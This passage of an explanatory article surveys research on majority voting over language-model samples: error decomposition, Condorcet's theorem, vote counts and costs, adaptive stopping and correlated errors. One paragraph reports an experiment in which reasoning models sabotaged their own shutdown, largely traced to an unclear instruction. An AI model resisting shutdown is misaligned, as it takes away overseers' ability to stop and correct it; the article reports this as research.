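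Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data on the hardest fifth of the knowledge questions. These included how often two samples disagreed and how often a sample differed from the most common answer. In all three families, including Qwen3, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest. Both results can be true, because larger models may vary less overall while randomness makes up more of the error they still have. For someone deciding whether to pay for a vote, the amount of random error matters more than its share of the total error.

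The objection applies most directly to the comparisons between model sizes. For the leading models, the main results used a format in which each sample gave a probability for every option, so the formula above doesn't apply exactly. The coding measure has a milder version of the same problem. If an agent passes a test in a share p of its runs, its squared bias on that test is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and the random share of its error is p. An agent that passes more often therefore looks more incoherent. The objection is weaker against the finding about long reasoning, because the longer and shorter halves were about equally accurate, so differences in accuracy can't explain most of that gap.

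### When variation isn't error

Some variation comes more from the question than from the model. In an experiment cited by Graham and colleagues, reasoning models were told to finish a set of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down, and they often sabotaged the shutdown. In a later test by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, most of this resistance, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Different runs had apparently interpreted an unclear instruction differently. Clarifying the prompt addressed the cause, whereas a vote would have picked the more common interpretation, which might not be the one the user intended.

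Variation isn't worth removing when it comes from a model's indifference between the options. Averaging the choices it is forced to make may reveal only a slight bias, such as a tendency to pick the first option listed.

To avoid both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions, such as whether someone who has had four beers can drive home and whether the finder of a lost wallet may keep the cash. Models could answer freely, and consistently refusing or saying "I have no preference" counted as one position. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted each set of 20 answers into groups that contradicted one another. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all the answers are compatible, and converted it into an effective number of positions.

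The leading models' average of 1.06 is what a model would score if, for example, one of its 20 answers differed on about 30% of the questions and none differed on the rest. Depending on the model, between 71% and 94% of questions produced no contradiction, so a vote had little noise to remove. But the researchers chose questions that a sensible agent should answer consistently, and they caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent. The test also didn't measure bias, so a model that gave the same bad advice 20 times would score perfectly. Hägele and colleagues found the largest random share of error when models used tools, worked on long tasks or reasoned at length. This test involved no tools or long tasks, and most of the models capable of extended reasoning had it switched off.

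## How many votes does it take, and what do they cost?

Even when an agent's errors on a question are entirely random, a few votes may not remove them. The number needed ranges from about five to many thousands, depending mainly on how much more often the agent gives the right answer than the most common wrong one.

### The chance that a majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run independently gives the right one with probability p. With three runs, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) because any one of the three could be the wrong one. At p = 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%.

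The same reasoning works for any odd number of votes n:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here k is the number of right votes, and the bracketed term counts the ways of choosing which k of the n runs are right. The formula gives these chances of a right majority:

| Votes | p = 0.4 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 32% | 52% | 68% | 99% |
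| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 15% | 54% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The columns for 0.4 and 0.6 mirror each other. Voting makes a model give its usual answer to a question more often, whether that answer is right or wrong.

This is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) contains a proof that when p is above one half, accuracy rises with every added pair of votes and approaches 100%. A pair of new votes can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by one. It does harm if the right answer was one ahead and both new votes are wrong, and it helps if the right answer was one behind and both new votes are right. With n = 2m + 1 votes so far, the net gain is

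$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{2m+1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

which is positive exactly when p is above one half. Going from one vote to three at p = 0.6 adds 0.24 × 0.2, or 4.8 percentage points. Adding a single vote to an odd number brings nothing: if a coin toss settles ties, ten votes are exactly as accurate as nine.

Human juries fit the theorem's independence condition poorly, because jurors hear the same speeches and talk to each other. Separate runs of a model on one fixed prompt come much closer to meeting it, because each run draws its own random tokens. But p is the probability of a correct answer on a single question. A model that scores 60% on a test may be right every time on 60% of the questions and wrong every time on the rest, and voting would then change none of its answers.

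### Near a tie

The number of right votes averages np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For a 99% chance of a right majority, the average has to be about 2.33 standard deviations above n/2. Solving for n gives

$$n \approx \frac{5.4\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

The number of votes needed therefore grows as one over the square of the distance between p and one half. At p = 0.6 it takes about 130 votes, at 0.55 about 540, and at 0.51 over 13,000. The approximation is poor when few votes are needed. At p = 0.9, for example, it gives three, while the exact formula gives five.

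A near-tie takes many votes to resolve because the difference in frequency between the two answers is small and hard to detect. Requiring more certainty adds far fewer votes than a near-tie does. At p = 0.6, going from 99% to 99.9% reliability raises the number of votes from about 130 to about 230.

A reliable way to check answers avoids this problem. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares voting with "best-of-n", which scores each sample and keeps the highest. If Δ is the gap in probability between the right answer and the runner-up, voting needs a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², while best-of-n needs only about 1/Δ. The proof assumes a scorer that gives its top score only to the right answer, so one right sample is enough. At p = 0.51, seven runs would include at least one right answer 99% of the time,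 whereas voting would need 13,000 runs. Computer-checked proofs and good software tests come close to this ideal, but many questions have no such check.

### More than two answers

When there are many possible answers, the accuracy of a vote also depends on whether the wrong runs agree. Suppose 40% of runs give the right answer. If all the wrong runs give the same answer, a vote over nine runs is right only 27% of the time. If every wrong run gives a different answer, two correct runs are enough to win, and the vote is right about 94% of the time.

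Stored test results often record whether each run was right but not what it answered, so they aren't enough to determine how accurate voting would be. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) makes this point and derives the range of voting accuracies that such a record allows. On one large benchmark, also recording the answer options and the runs that gave no answer narrowed that range by more than half.

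Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, extend the theorem to many answers: the chance that a vote returns anything but the modal answer falls exponentially with the number of votes. The speed depends on the probabilities of the two most common answers, p₁ and p₂. For 99% reliability against a single close rival, the approximation above becomes

$$n \approx \frac{5.4\,[\,p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

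With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two leading answers, this again gives 130 votes. With 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining runs scattered over many rare answers, it gives about 50. The gap is 0.2 in both cases, but in the second case most runs go to neither leading answer, so the difference between the leaders' counts varies less by chance.

For this reason, Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measure closeness by the margin (√p₁ − √p₂)² rather than the simple gap. They took 100 samples per question from three open models and compared the margin on each question with how fast voting errors fell. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1.00 in the four combinations of model and test that they highlight.

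Voting reduces error much more slowly across a whole set of questions than on a typical one. The easy questions settle after a few votes, so the remaining errors come increasingly from questions where the top answers are nearly tied. Feng and colleagues show that for a broad class of question sets, the error that voting can still remove shrinks as one over the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. This applies only to questions whose most common answer is right, because on the others more votes bring more errors.

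### Averaging instead of voting

A vote counts only which answer each sample chose. If the samples also come with probabilities, averaging those and picking the option with the highest average can give a different result. If two samples give option A a probability of 55% and a third gives it 10%, and the remaining probability goes to B, option A wins the vote by two to one. But its average probability is 40%, so averaging selects B.

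In their ensembling experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 samples from o4-mini for every question in the GPQA science test. They averaged the samples' probabilities for each option in ensembles of up to 32 samples, and at each size compared ten ensembles with no samples in common. Variance fell as 1/E, where E is the number of samples in the ensemble, and bias stayed the same.

Averaging E samples divides the variance by E, as it does when pooling neurons with independent noise. If squared bias and variance each contribute 0.10 to a model's error, the total is 0.20 for one sample, 0.125 for an ensemble of four and about 0.103 for an ensemble of 32. Nearly all the benefit comes early, as the error approaches the 0.10 that is due to bias. The 1/E rule applies to the variance of averaged probabilities, but voting errors fall much faster on a question with a clear favourite. If each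 sample picks the favourite with probability p = 0.9, five votes reduce errors from 10% to under 1%.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, using eight open models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56% of cases.

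Combining probabilities is more clearly useful when answers are hard to count. Arzhantsev and colleagues had a model write several separate chains of reasoning, then built a single answer from tokens that were likely after each chain. This did about as well as voting on mathematics, and on programming tasks it gave the best results of the methods they compared.

### What the extra votes cost

Each vote requires another complete chain of reasoning, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of votes while the gains shrink. *OptScale* (2025) includes results for 8 and 64 votes with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model without special reasoning training. The tokens are averages per question:

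| Model and test | Accuracy, 8 votes | Accuracy, 64 votes | Tokens, 8 votes | Tokens, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 95.2% | 95.4% | 30,601 | 230,402 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 95,235 | 721,405 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 58.6% | 60.8% | 9,609 | 70,643 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.2% | 2,160 | 14,697 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and AIME is an American competition for school students. The extra 56 votes used about seven times as many tokens as the original eight and gained the weaker model about two points. The stronger model gained almost nothing on MATH-500 and scored lower on AIME 2025, though that drop amounts to only one of the test's 30 problems. Loo likewise found that gains levelled off early with newer models and that accuracy sometimes fell at high sample counts.

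As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, small gains partly reflect how few errors remain. Althoubi compared one vote with eight on MATH-500 and found an average gain of 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for non-reasoning models. In both groups, though, the gain was a quarter of the errors left to remove. A buyer pays for the extra tokens either way, so the smaller gain is still worse value.

Voting can take less time than a longer chain of reasoning because the runs can happen at the same time. According to *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025), this means the waiting time grows only modestly with the number of runs. It still grows because the vote has to wait for the slowest run. If one run in ten is unusually slow, a vote of 16 will include at least one slow run 81% of the time. Running in parallel does not reduce the total computation.

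Processing a shared prompt once reduces the computation needed for repeated sampling. Before writing anything, a model converts the prompt into intermediate results, which a server can store and reuse for every sample. Suppose an agent has a history of 20,000 tokens and needs 500 tokens to choose its next action. Ten samples would process 205,000 tokens if run separately, but only 25,000 if they share the history. The saving is negligible on a short mathematics problem, because nearly all the tokens are in the reasoning, which each sample has to produce separately.

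### Stopping early

Taking a fixed number of votes wastes computation on easy questions. If the first five runs agree, another 59 will rarely change the result. Adaptive stopping checks the count as votes arrive and ends sampling when the leading answer seems unlikely to change.

The most cautious rule, used in *EMS* (2026), is to stop when the remaining votes can no longer change the winner. In a vote of nine between two answers, that happens as soon as one answer has five votes. This takes 5.6 votes on average at p = 0.9 and 7.4 at p = 0.6. The rule always gives the same result as the full vote, but it always needs more than half of the votes.

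Aggarwal and colleagues proposed a bolder rule in 2023, which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) sets out in steps:

1. Count the votes for the two most common answers, v₁ and v₂, and ignore the rest.
2. Treat every possible value of the leader's true share of those votes as equally likely beforehand. After the votes, the probabilities for that share follow a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution.
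3. Stop when the distribution puts more than a chosen probability, such as 95%, on a share above one half.

At 95%, this rule ends the vote after four identical answers. With one dissenting vote, the leading answer needs six votes, and with two it needs eight. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) point out in *Strategic Self-Consistency* that the 95% is not a guarantee. One reason is that the rule checks the count after every vote, and each check is another chance to stop while the wrong answer is ahead by luck.

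Stricter rules account for the repeated checks. PPR-1v1 keeps the chance of stopping on an answer other than the modal one below a chosen limit, however many checks it makes. With two possible answers and a limit of 5%, it needs eight identical votes to stop, while the Beta rule needs four. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's procedure offers a similar guarantee when the number of possible answers is unknown. It tests the leader against the runner-up and against all other answers combined, and stops when the leader passes both tests. *CITE* (2026) provides such a test for an answer named in advance. All these guarantees concern finding the modal answer, which may still be wrong.

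Feng and colleagues measured the savings when a fixed budget covers many questions at once. Their method, Blend-ASC, always gives the next sample to the question whose leader is least secure. It judges security by the Beta rule at first and shifts gradually towards PPR-1v1. These are the average numbers of samples per question needed to match 64 fixed votes, with the temperature at 0.8:

| Model and questions | Beta rule | Blend-ASC |
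|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 13 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 7 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPQA | 33 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA | 13 | 8 |

Over all six combinations tested, Blend-ASC used 6.8 times fewer samples than fixed voting. At a temperature of 1.0, the factor was only 3.1. These figures exclude questions where the most common answer is wrong, so they measure how quickly the method reaches a stable answer, not how many samples it would need to reach a given score on a real test.

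In *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a stopping rule that also used the model's confidence cut the computation needed for voting on the complete GSM8K test by about 70% for a small Gemma model, with little change in accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) describes a filter that skips the vote on some prompts. The best version skipped it on 59% to 100% of prompts for small Qwen models but only 10% to 58% for Gemma models, so the saving depends heavily on the model.

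The computation saved on easy questions can be used on questions where the vote is close. In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), single runs averaged 70.7% on a set of about 1,000 questions, and a vote of 16 runs scored 74.6%. All 16 runs agreed on 457 of the questions. Adding samples, up to 512 per question, wherever the winner was fewer than 12 votes ahead raised the score to 77.3%. The closest votes were the least stable. When the researchers added 16 samples to each of 201 questions with a lead of six or less, 33 answers changed, and 29 of those had started with a lead of two or less.

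Adaptive stopping also makes overcharging possible when the company that runs the model decides how many samples to bill for. In the scheme Qiu and colleagues describe, a dishonest provider holds back an answer that would end the vote and generates another. If the new answer wouldn't also end the vote, the provider lists it before the one it held back. The customer sees answers that the model really generated, in a list that stops exactly where the rule says it should. Even the best possible statistical audit, set to wrongly flag honest providers no more than 10% of the time, left room for overcharging. The scheme works best on questions where the vote is close, since honest votes on those also run long.

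### Longer reasoning or a stronger model

The money for extra votes could instead pay for one longer chain of reasoning. Studies that compare the two at equal computation have produced opposite results. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), chains that built on earlier ones beat parallel voting in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where six successive chains from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 76.7% and six parallel ones scored 30.0%. But in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), parallel voting did better on the same competition with all three models tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

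The length of each run may explain much of the difference. *The Sequential Edge* reports an efficiency of 13.8 percentage points per 1,000 tokens for its six-chain setting. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if that figure covers all six chains, they used at most about 7,000 tokens in total. The much smaller QwQ-32B used about 12,000 tokens in each run on AIME 2025, and eight of its runs scored 66.7% by vote. The parallel chains in *The Sequential Edge* may therefore have been too short to finish the problems, and voting can't recover an answer that no run reached.

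Other results fit this explanation. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tested a method in which a small model reasons in rounds and summarises its progress between them. On olympiad problems, one run of 256,000 tokens did significantly better than a vote over 16 runs of 16,000 tokens each, which uses the same total number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looked at long tasks made up of simple steps. At each turn, a Gemma 3 model either reasoned before answering or used the same number of tokens to vote over many answers given without reasoning. Voting helped a little, but much less than reasoning, and less than switching to a larger model.

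It therefore seems best to give each run a large enough budget to finish before adding more runs. The budget needed depends on the task, and *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that no single strategy is best everywhere. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still lists comparisons at matched budgets among the field's open problems.

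Using a stronger model is often cheaper than taking many votes from a weaker one. On a question with two answers, a model that is right 60% of the time needs 25 votes to reach 85% accuracy by majority vote. A model that is right 85% of the time on its own is cheaper unless each of its runs costs more than 25 times as much.

Measured comparisons mostly favour the stronger model too, although they involve votes among different models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among twelve models on medical questions scored 88.0% and cost 10.2 times as much as the best of the twelve, which scored 88.3% alone. The best committee of four scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the best model's price, but it could be identified only with hindsight. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), eight votes from a stronger model were more accurate alone than when combined with a weaker model's votes,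 even though the combination used more computation.

Cheap models can still be worth using when the budget is small. In *Consensus Is All You Need* (2025), a vote among four weaker models scored 84.2% for roughly half the price of a single run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 89.4%. Because the vote was both cheaper and less accurate, the comparison doesn't establish which option is better value, although the study presents the vote as cost-efficient.

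### A worked budget

The QwQ-32B results on MATH-500 can be turned into a budget for the whole set of 500 problems. At a round price of one dollar per million tokens, which makes other prices easy to work out, the bill is:

| Votes per problem | Total tokens | Cost | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 million | $2 | about 470 |
| 8 | 15.3 million | $15 | 476 |
| 64 | 115.2 million | $115 | 477 |

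The number of right answers from a single vote is estimated from Althoubi's average gain for reasoning models. On that estimate, going from one vote to eight adds about $13 to the cost and brings five or six more right answers, or a little over $2 each. Going from eight to 64 adds $100 and brings one more, which could easily be luck. If adaptive stopping saved as much here as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cost of 64 votes would fall from $115 to about $13. For $115, the buyer could also ask a model that charges 60 times as much per token to solve each problem once, if it used the same number of tokens per answer.

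Such price differences exist. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), a study of forecasting published in August 2026, found that the price of a call varied by a factor of roughly 100 among 25 models. These were the measured costs and scores on one of its benchmarks:

| Who votes | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, chosen for its past performance | $1.31 | 0.790 |
| All 17 open models | $9.66 | 0.790 |
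| All 25 models | $21.26 | 0.800 |

A vote among all 25 models cost 16 times as much as the single model and scored 0.01 higher. Choosing that single model required questions with known answers, which a buyer may not have. A vote among three representative models cost $4.51 and scored higher than the vote among all 25, so the choice of models mattered more than the number of votes.

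## What happens when the samples share a mistake?

Majority voting can't remove a mistake that most of the samples make, however many samples are drawn. Researchers often call such samples correlated. The term can mislead when the samples come from a single model, because they are correlated only across a set of questions, not on any one question.

### Independent samples, unequal questions

Because samples of one prompt are independent, anyone who knows p for a question learns nothing more about the second sample from an error in the first. Across a whole test, though, p varies. A wrong first answer then suggests that the question is a hard one, and that the second answer will probably be wrong too. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes the same effect in groups of different models. For repeated samples from one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive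 and Compensatory Tasks*, give the correlation between two samples' correctness as

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where p̄ is the average of p over the questions and Var(p) is its variance. If p were the same for every question, r would be zero.

Suppose a test consists of two-answer questions of three kinds. The binomial formula gives these accuracies:

| Questions | 1 vote | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes | Limit |
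|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with p = 0.9 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 30% with p = 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% | 100% |
| 20% with p = 0.2 | 20% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Whole test | 67% | 71% | 75% | 79% | 80% |

As votes are added, accuracy converges to 80%, the share of questions whose most common answer is right. The first two groups add a total of 17 points, and the last group subtracts four as its accuracy falls to zero. Using the average of 67% as the p of every question would predict 96% accuracy with 25 votes, but the actual accuracy would be 75%.

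### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.2, a hundred votes are equivalent to about 4.8 independent votes, and adding more can never raise that figure above five. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of a mathematics contest, applies the formula to samples from one model and calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes.

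As *Odds Law* (2026) makes clear, the formula matches the variance of the share of correct votes, not the accuracy of the majority. The test above has an r of 0.33, so by the formula its votes are never worth more than about three independent ones. A second test, with p = 0.94 on half its questions and 0.40 on the other half, has the same average accuracy of 67% and the same r. Yet voting raises accuracy to 80% on the first test and lowers it to 50% on the second. The result depends on how many questions have p below one half. If every question had p above one half, accuracy would approach 100% as votes were added, however large r was.

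The correlation does limit how much voting can change. On a two-answer question, a vote can move accuracy by at most the smaller of p and 1 − p, and that is never more than 2p(1 − p). Averaging over the questions gives Fortuna and Bertalanič's bound:

$$|\text{change}| \le 2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,(1-r)$$

For both tests the bound is about 30 points, compared with actual changes of +13 and −17.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured these quantities for 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters on five sets of questions and found an average correlation of 0.78. They also estimated each model's answer probabilities on each question and used them to predict the accuracy of votes of different sizes, assuming the samples were independent. The predictions were off by half a point on average, which is good evidence that a model's samples on any given question were independent.

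Going from two samples to thirty added 0.3 to 1.3 points on the five sets. The prompts asked for an answer before any reasoning, so there was little variation for voting to average out. Two models reasoned first anyway and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from thirty samples. Raising one model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered r but didn't improve the vote, because the extra variation produced wrong answers.

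Averaging did no better on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors were measured in powers of ten, and about 87% of the average squared error was bias on individual questions. Even unlimited sampling could have removed only the other 13%. About a quarter of the reference answers were implausible, but the bias share was still 82% without them.

### When most questions get worse

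Voting can lower accuracy on most questions while raising the average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took at least 64 samples from each of two small models on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. He compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, 1 sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
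| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

More questions lose accuracy from voting than gain it, but the losses are smaller. Suppose 25% of samples give the right answer and 60% give one particular wrong answer. A single sample is right a quarter of the time and a large vote almost never, so voting lowers accuracy by 25 points. The loss can't reach 50 points, because a right answer with that share of the samples would win the vote. But with four options, an answer can win with barely more than 25% of the votes, so a gain can approach 75 points. The largest loss for either model was 47 points, and a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

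The high rates partly reflect how weak these models are. A model that guessed, with a slight arbitrary preference on each question, would favour a wrong option on about 75% of questions. Voting would lower its accuracy on those questions and leave its average at 25%. Llama's single-sample score was barely above 25%. Qwen is the better demonstration. Its rate was 60.3% on 151 of the questions, and Bahuguna had registered his predictions before testing them on those questions.

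Bahuguna then tried using agreement to decide when to take a full vote. His procedure drew eight samples and accepted the most common answer if at least 75% agreed. Otherwise, it took a full vote of 64. This reduced the number of samples but left accuracy within 0.2 points of always using 64. This is unsurprising because both routes estimate the model's most common answer, and neither can correct that answer when it is wrong.

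The more telling evidence is how often the winning answer was right at each level of agreement:

| Share of samples giving the winning answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement among samples was a somewhat more useful signal for Qwen and a useless one for Llama. Bahuguna estimates that a signal that picked the best sample size for each question would have added 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample score.

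### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Larger models show a similar weakness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants from a graduate course drew 265,000 samples from three versions of GPT-4.1, in batches of 50. Across the twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between how much the samples agreed and whether the majority was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement on GPQA but was no more accurate than the mini version. When at least 80% of the full model's samples agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time, compared with 28% for the mini version with written reasoning.

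Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the majority of the mini version's samples chose the same content in every order on only 35% of 48 questions. Samples that all see the options in one order share this error. Shuffling the options between samples would make the error vary, so a vote could average it out, but Ding analysed each order separately and doesn't report a vote across them.

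Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, studied newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about finance. Instead of resampling one prompt, they asked each question in its original form and in three altered versions, such as paraphrases, translations or reordered options. They scored consistency from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high:

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
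|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Errors were almost six times as common when consistency was low. But 60% of all errors were in the high-consistency group, because it contained nearly 90% of the answers. In about 78% of the errors in that group, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Errors that persist through rewording would probably persist through repeated sampling too.

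Agreement among samples can therefore help decide which answers a person should check first. But it is a poor basis for accepting answers unchecked, especially on questions the model often gets wrong.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Self-consistency relies on faulty reasoning to scatter its answers, and reasoning models scatter them less. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3 models of two sizes, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning while using the same trained weights. The comparison therefore excludes differences in size or training. He drew eight samples per question and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincided:

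$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number giving the particular wrong answer a. If four of six wrong samples give one answer and two give another, C is (12 + 2)/30, or 47%. The averages were:

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
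| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

AMC is another school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a general knowledge test with up to ten options. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. This could be because reasoning leaves fewer errors, and the remaining ones may be on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only questions with at least two errors in each setting. One comparison had too few such questions, and the other nine showed the same effect.

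Even so, voting removed the same share of errors for reasoning models as for the others on MATH-500, and a larger share on the other four tests (16% against 9%). Reasoning made the remaining errors harder to outvote, but it also left fewer questions on which they could win the vote. In the paired comparisons, it cut from 37% to 14% the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right.

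### Weighting votes by confidence

A weighted vote can, in principle, rescue a minority answer. Suppose right samples carry an average weight of a and wrong ones an average weight of b. On a two-answer question, the right answer wins in the long run if pa is greater than (1 − p)b, which means

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With equal weights, p must exceed one half. If right samples count double, p only has to exceed one third. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time, which needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy by plain vote but fewer than ten if right answers count double. Double weight wouldn't be enough for the questions with p = 0.2 in the earlier example, where right samples would have to count more than four times as much as wrong ones.

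The weights must separate right from wrong samples *on the same question*. A measure that is high on easy questions and low on hard ones can look accurate across a test but fail to do this. Bahuguna measured the odds Qwen assigned to its chosen option over the next best when answering. Across all questions, 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones passed a high threshold, but he detected no difference between right and wrong samples on the same question. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically gave their answer at odds of hundreds of millions to one. He infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer by that point, so the final token adds little information.

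In Althoubi's study, a high probability on the answer token indicated a right answer when Qwen3-8B had reasoning off, but a wrong answer when it had reasoning on. This helps explain why weighted voting did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of his 280 tests.

Other studies report gains. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, give shorter chains of reasoning more weight, because long chains are more often wrong. They adjust the weighting as questions arrive, treating each majority answer as if it were correct. In three sets of experiments, this raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 58.9%, from 71.8% to 73.7%, and from 56.7% to 62.4%. The first and last gains are the least reliable, because their plain-vote figures came from an earlier paper and some of the difference may come from how the two teams ran the models.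 In a fourth set, which used the researchers' own plain-vote results, the weighted vote was also better on average at every sample size from three to ten.

These results conflict with Althoubi's less than they seem to. He required each combination of method, model and test to show a significant gain on its own, which is hard with 83 to 500 questions. Parascandolo and colleagues report averages over many combinations. A true gain of a point or two could appear in their averages but not be significant in his individual comparisons. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an even smaller gain. On a trivia test with 16 samples, a confidence-weighted vote scored 79.1% and a plain vote 78.6%, while taking the most confident sample scored 77.8%.

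Althoubi didn't test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) tests one such method and reports 99.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 97.0% for a plain vote over 512 samples. The test has 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem.

Testing the reasoning itself gives a more promising signal. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts off each chain of thought partway, has the model finish it again, and gives more weight to answers that recur. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones across the models and tests it covers. The paper proves that when this holds, the weighting can recover a right answer that would lose a plain majority vote. The method takes extra computation because the model has to write the end of each chain again.

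No weighting of the original samples can select an answer that none of them gave. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, majority votes of 16 samples from three reasoning models were right on 78.4% of competition problems. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples only 43% of the time. Having the same model reason eight more times rarely changed the result, but having it write eight programs worked better. Replacing the vote only when at least six programs agreed on a different answer corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

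### Do different models make different mistakes?

A mistake that one model makes every time is bias, but a group of models might outvote it. Suppose three models are each consistently right on 80% of questions. A majority vote among them is right on 89.6% of questions if their errors are independent, but on only 80% if they all fail on the same questions.

Real models are somewhere in between, and adding more of them doesn't remove the errors they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for a group in which every model has accuracy α and a hidden common factor links their errors with correlation ρ. With unlimited models, the error rate falls only to

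$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, the floor is about 3% at ρ = 0.2 and 12% at ρ = 0.5. Correlation also makes unanimity less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates a panel that would be unanimously wrong once in twenty million questions if its members erred independently. With the same two correlations, this happened about once in 2,000 questions and once in 66.

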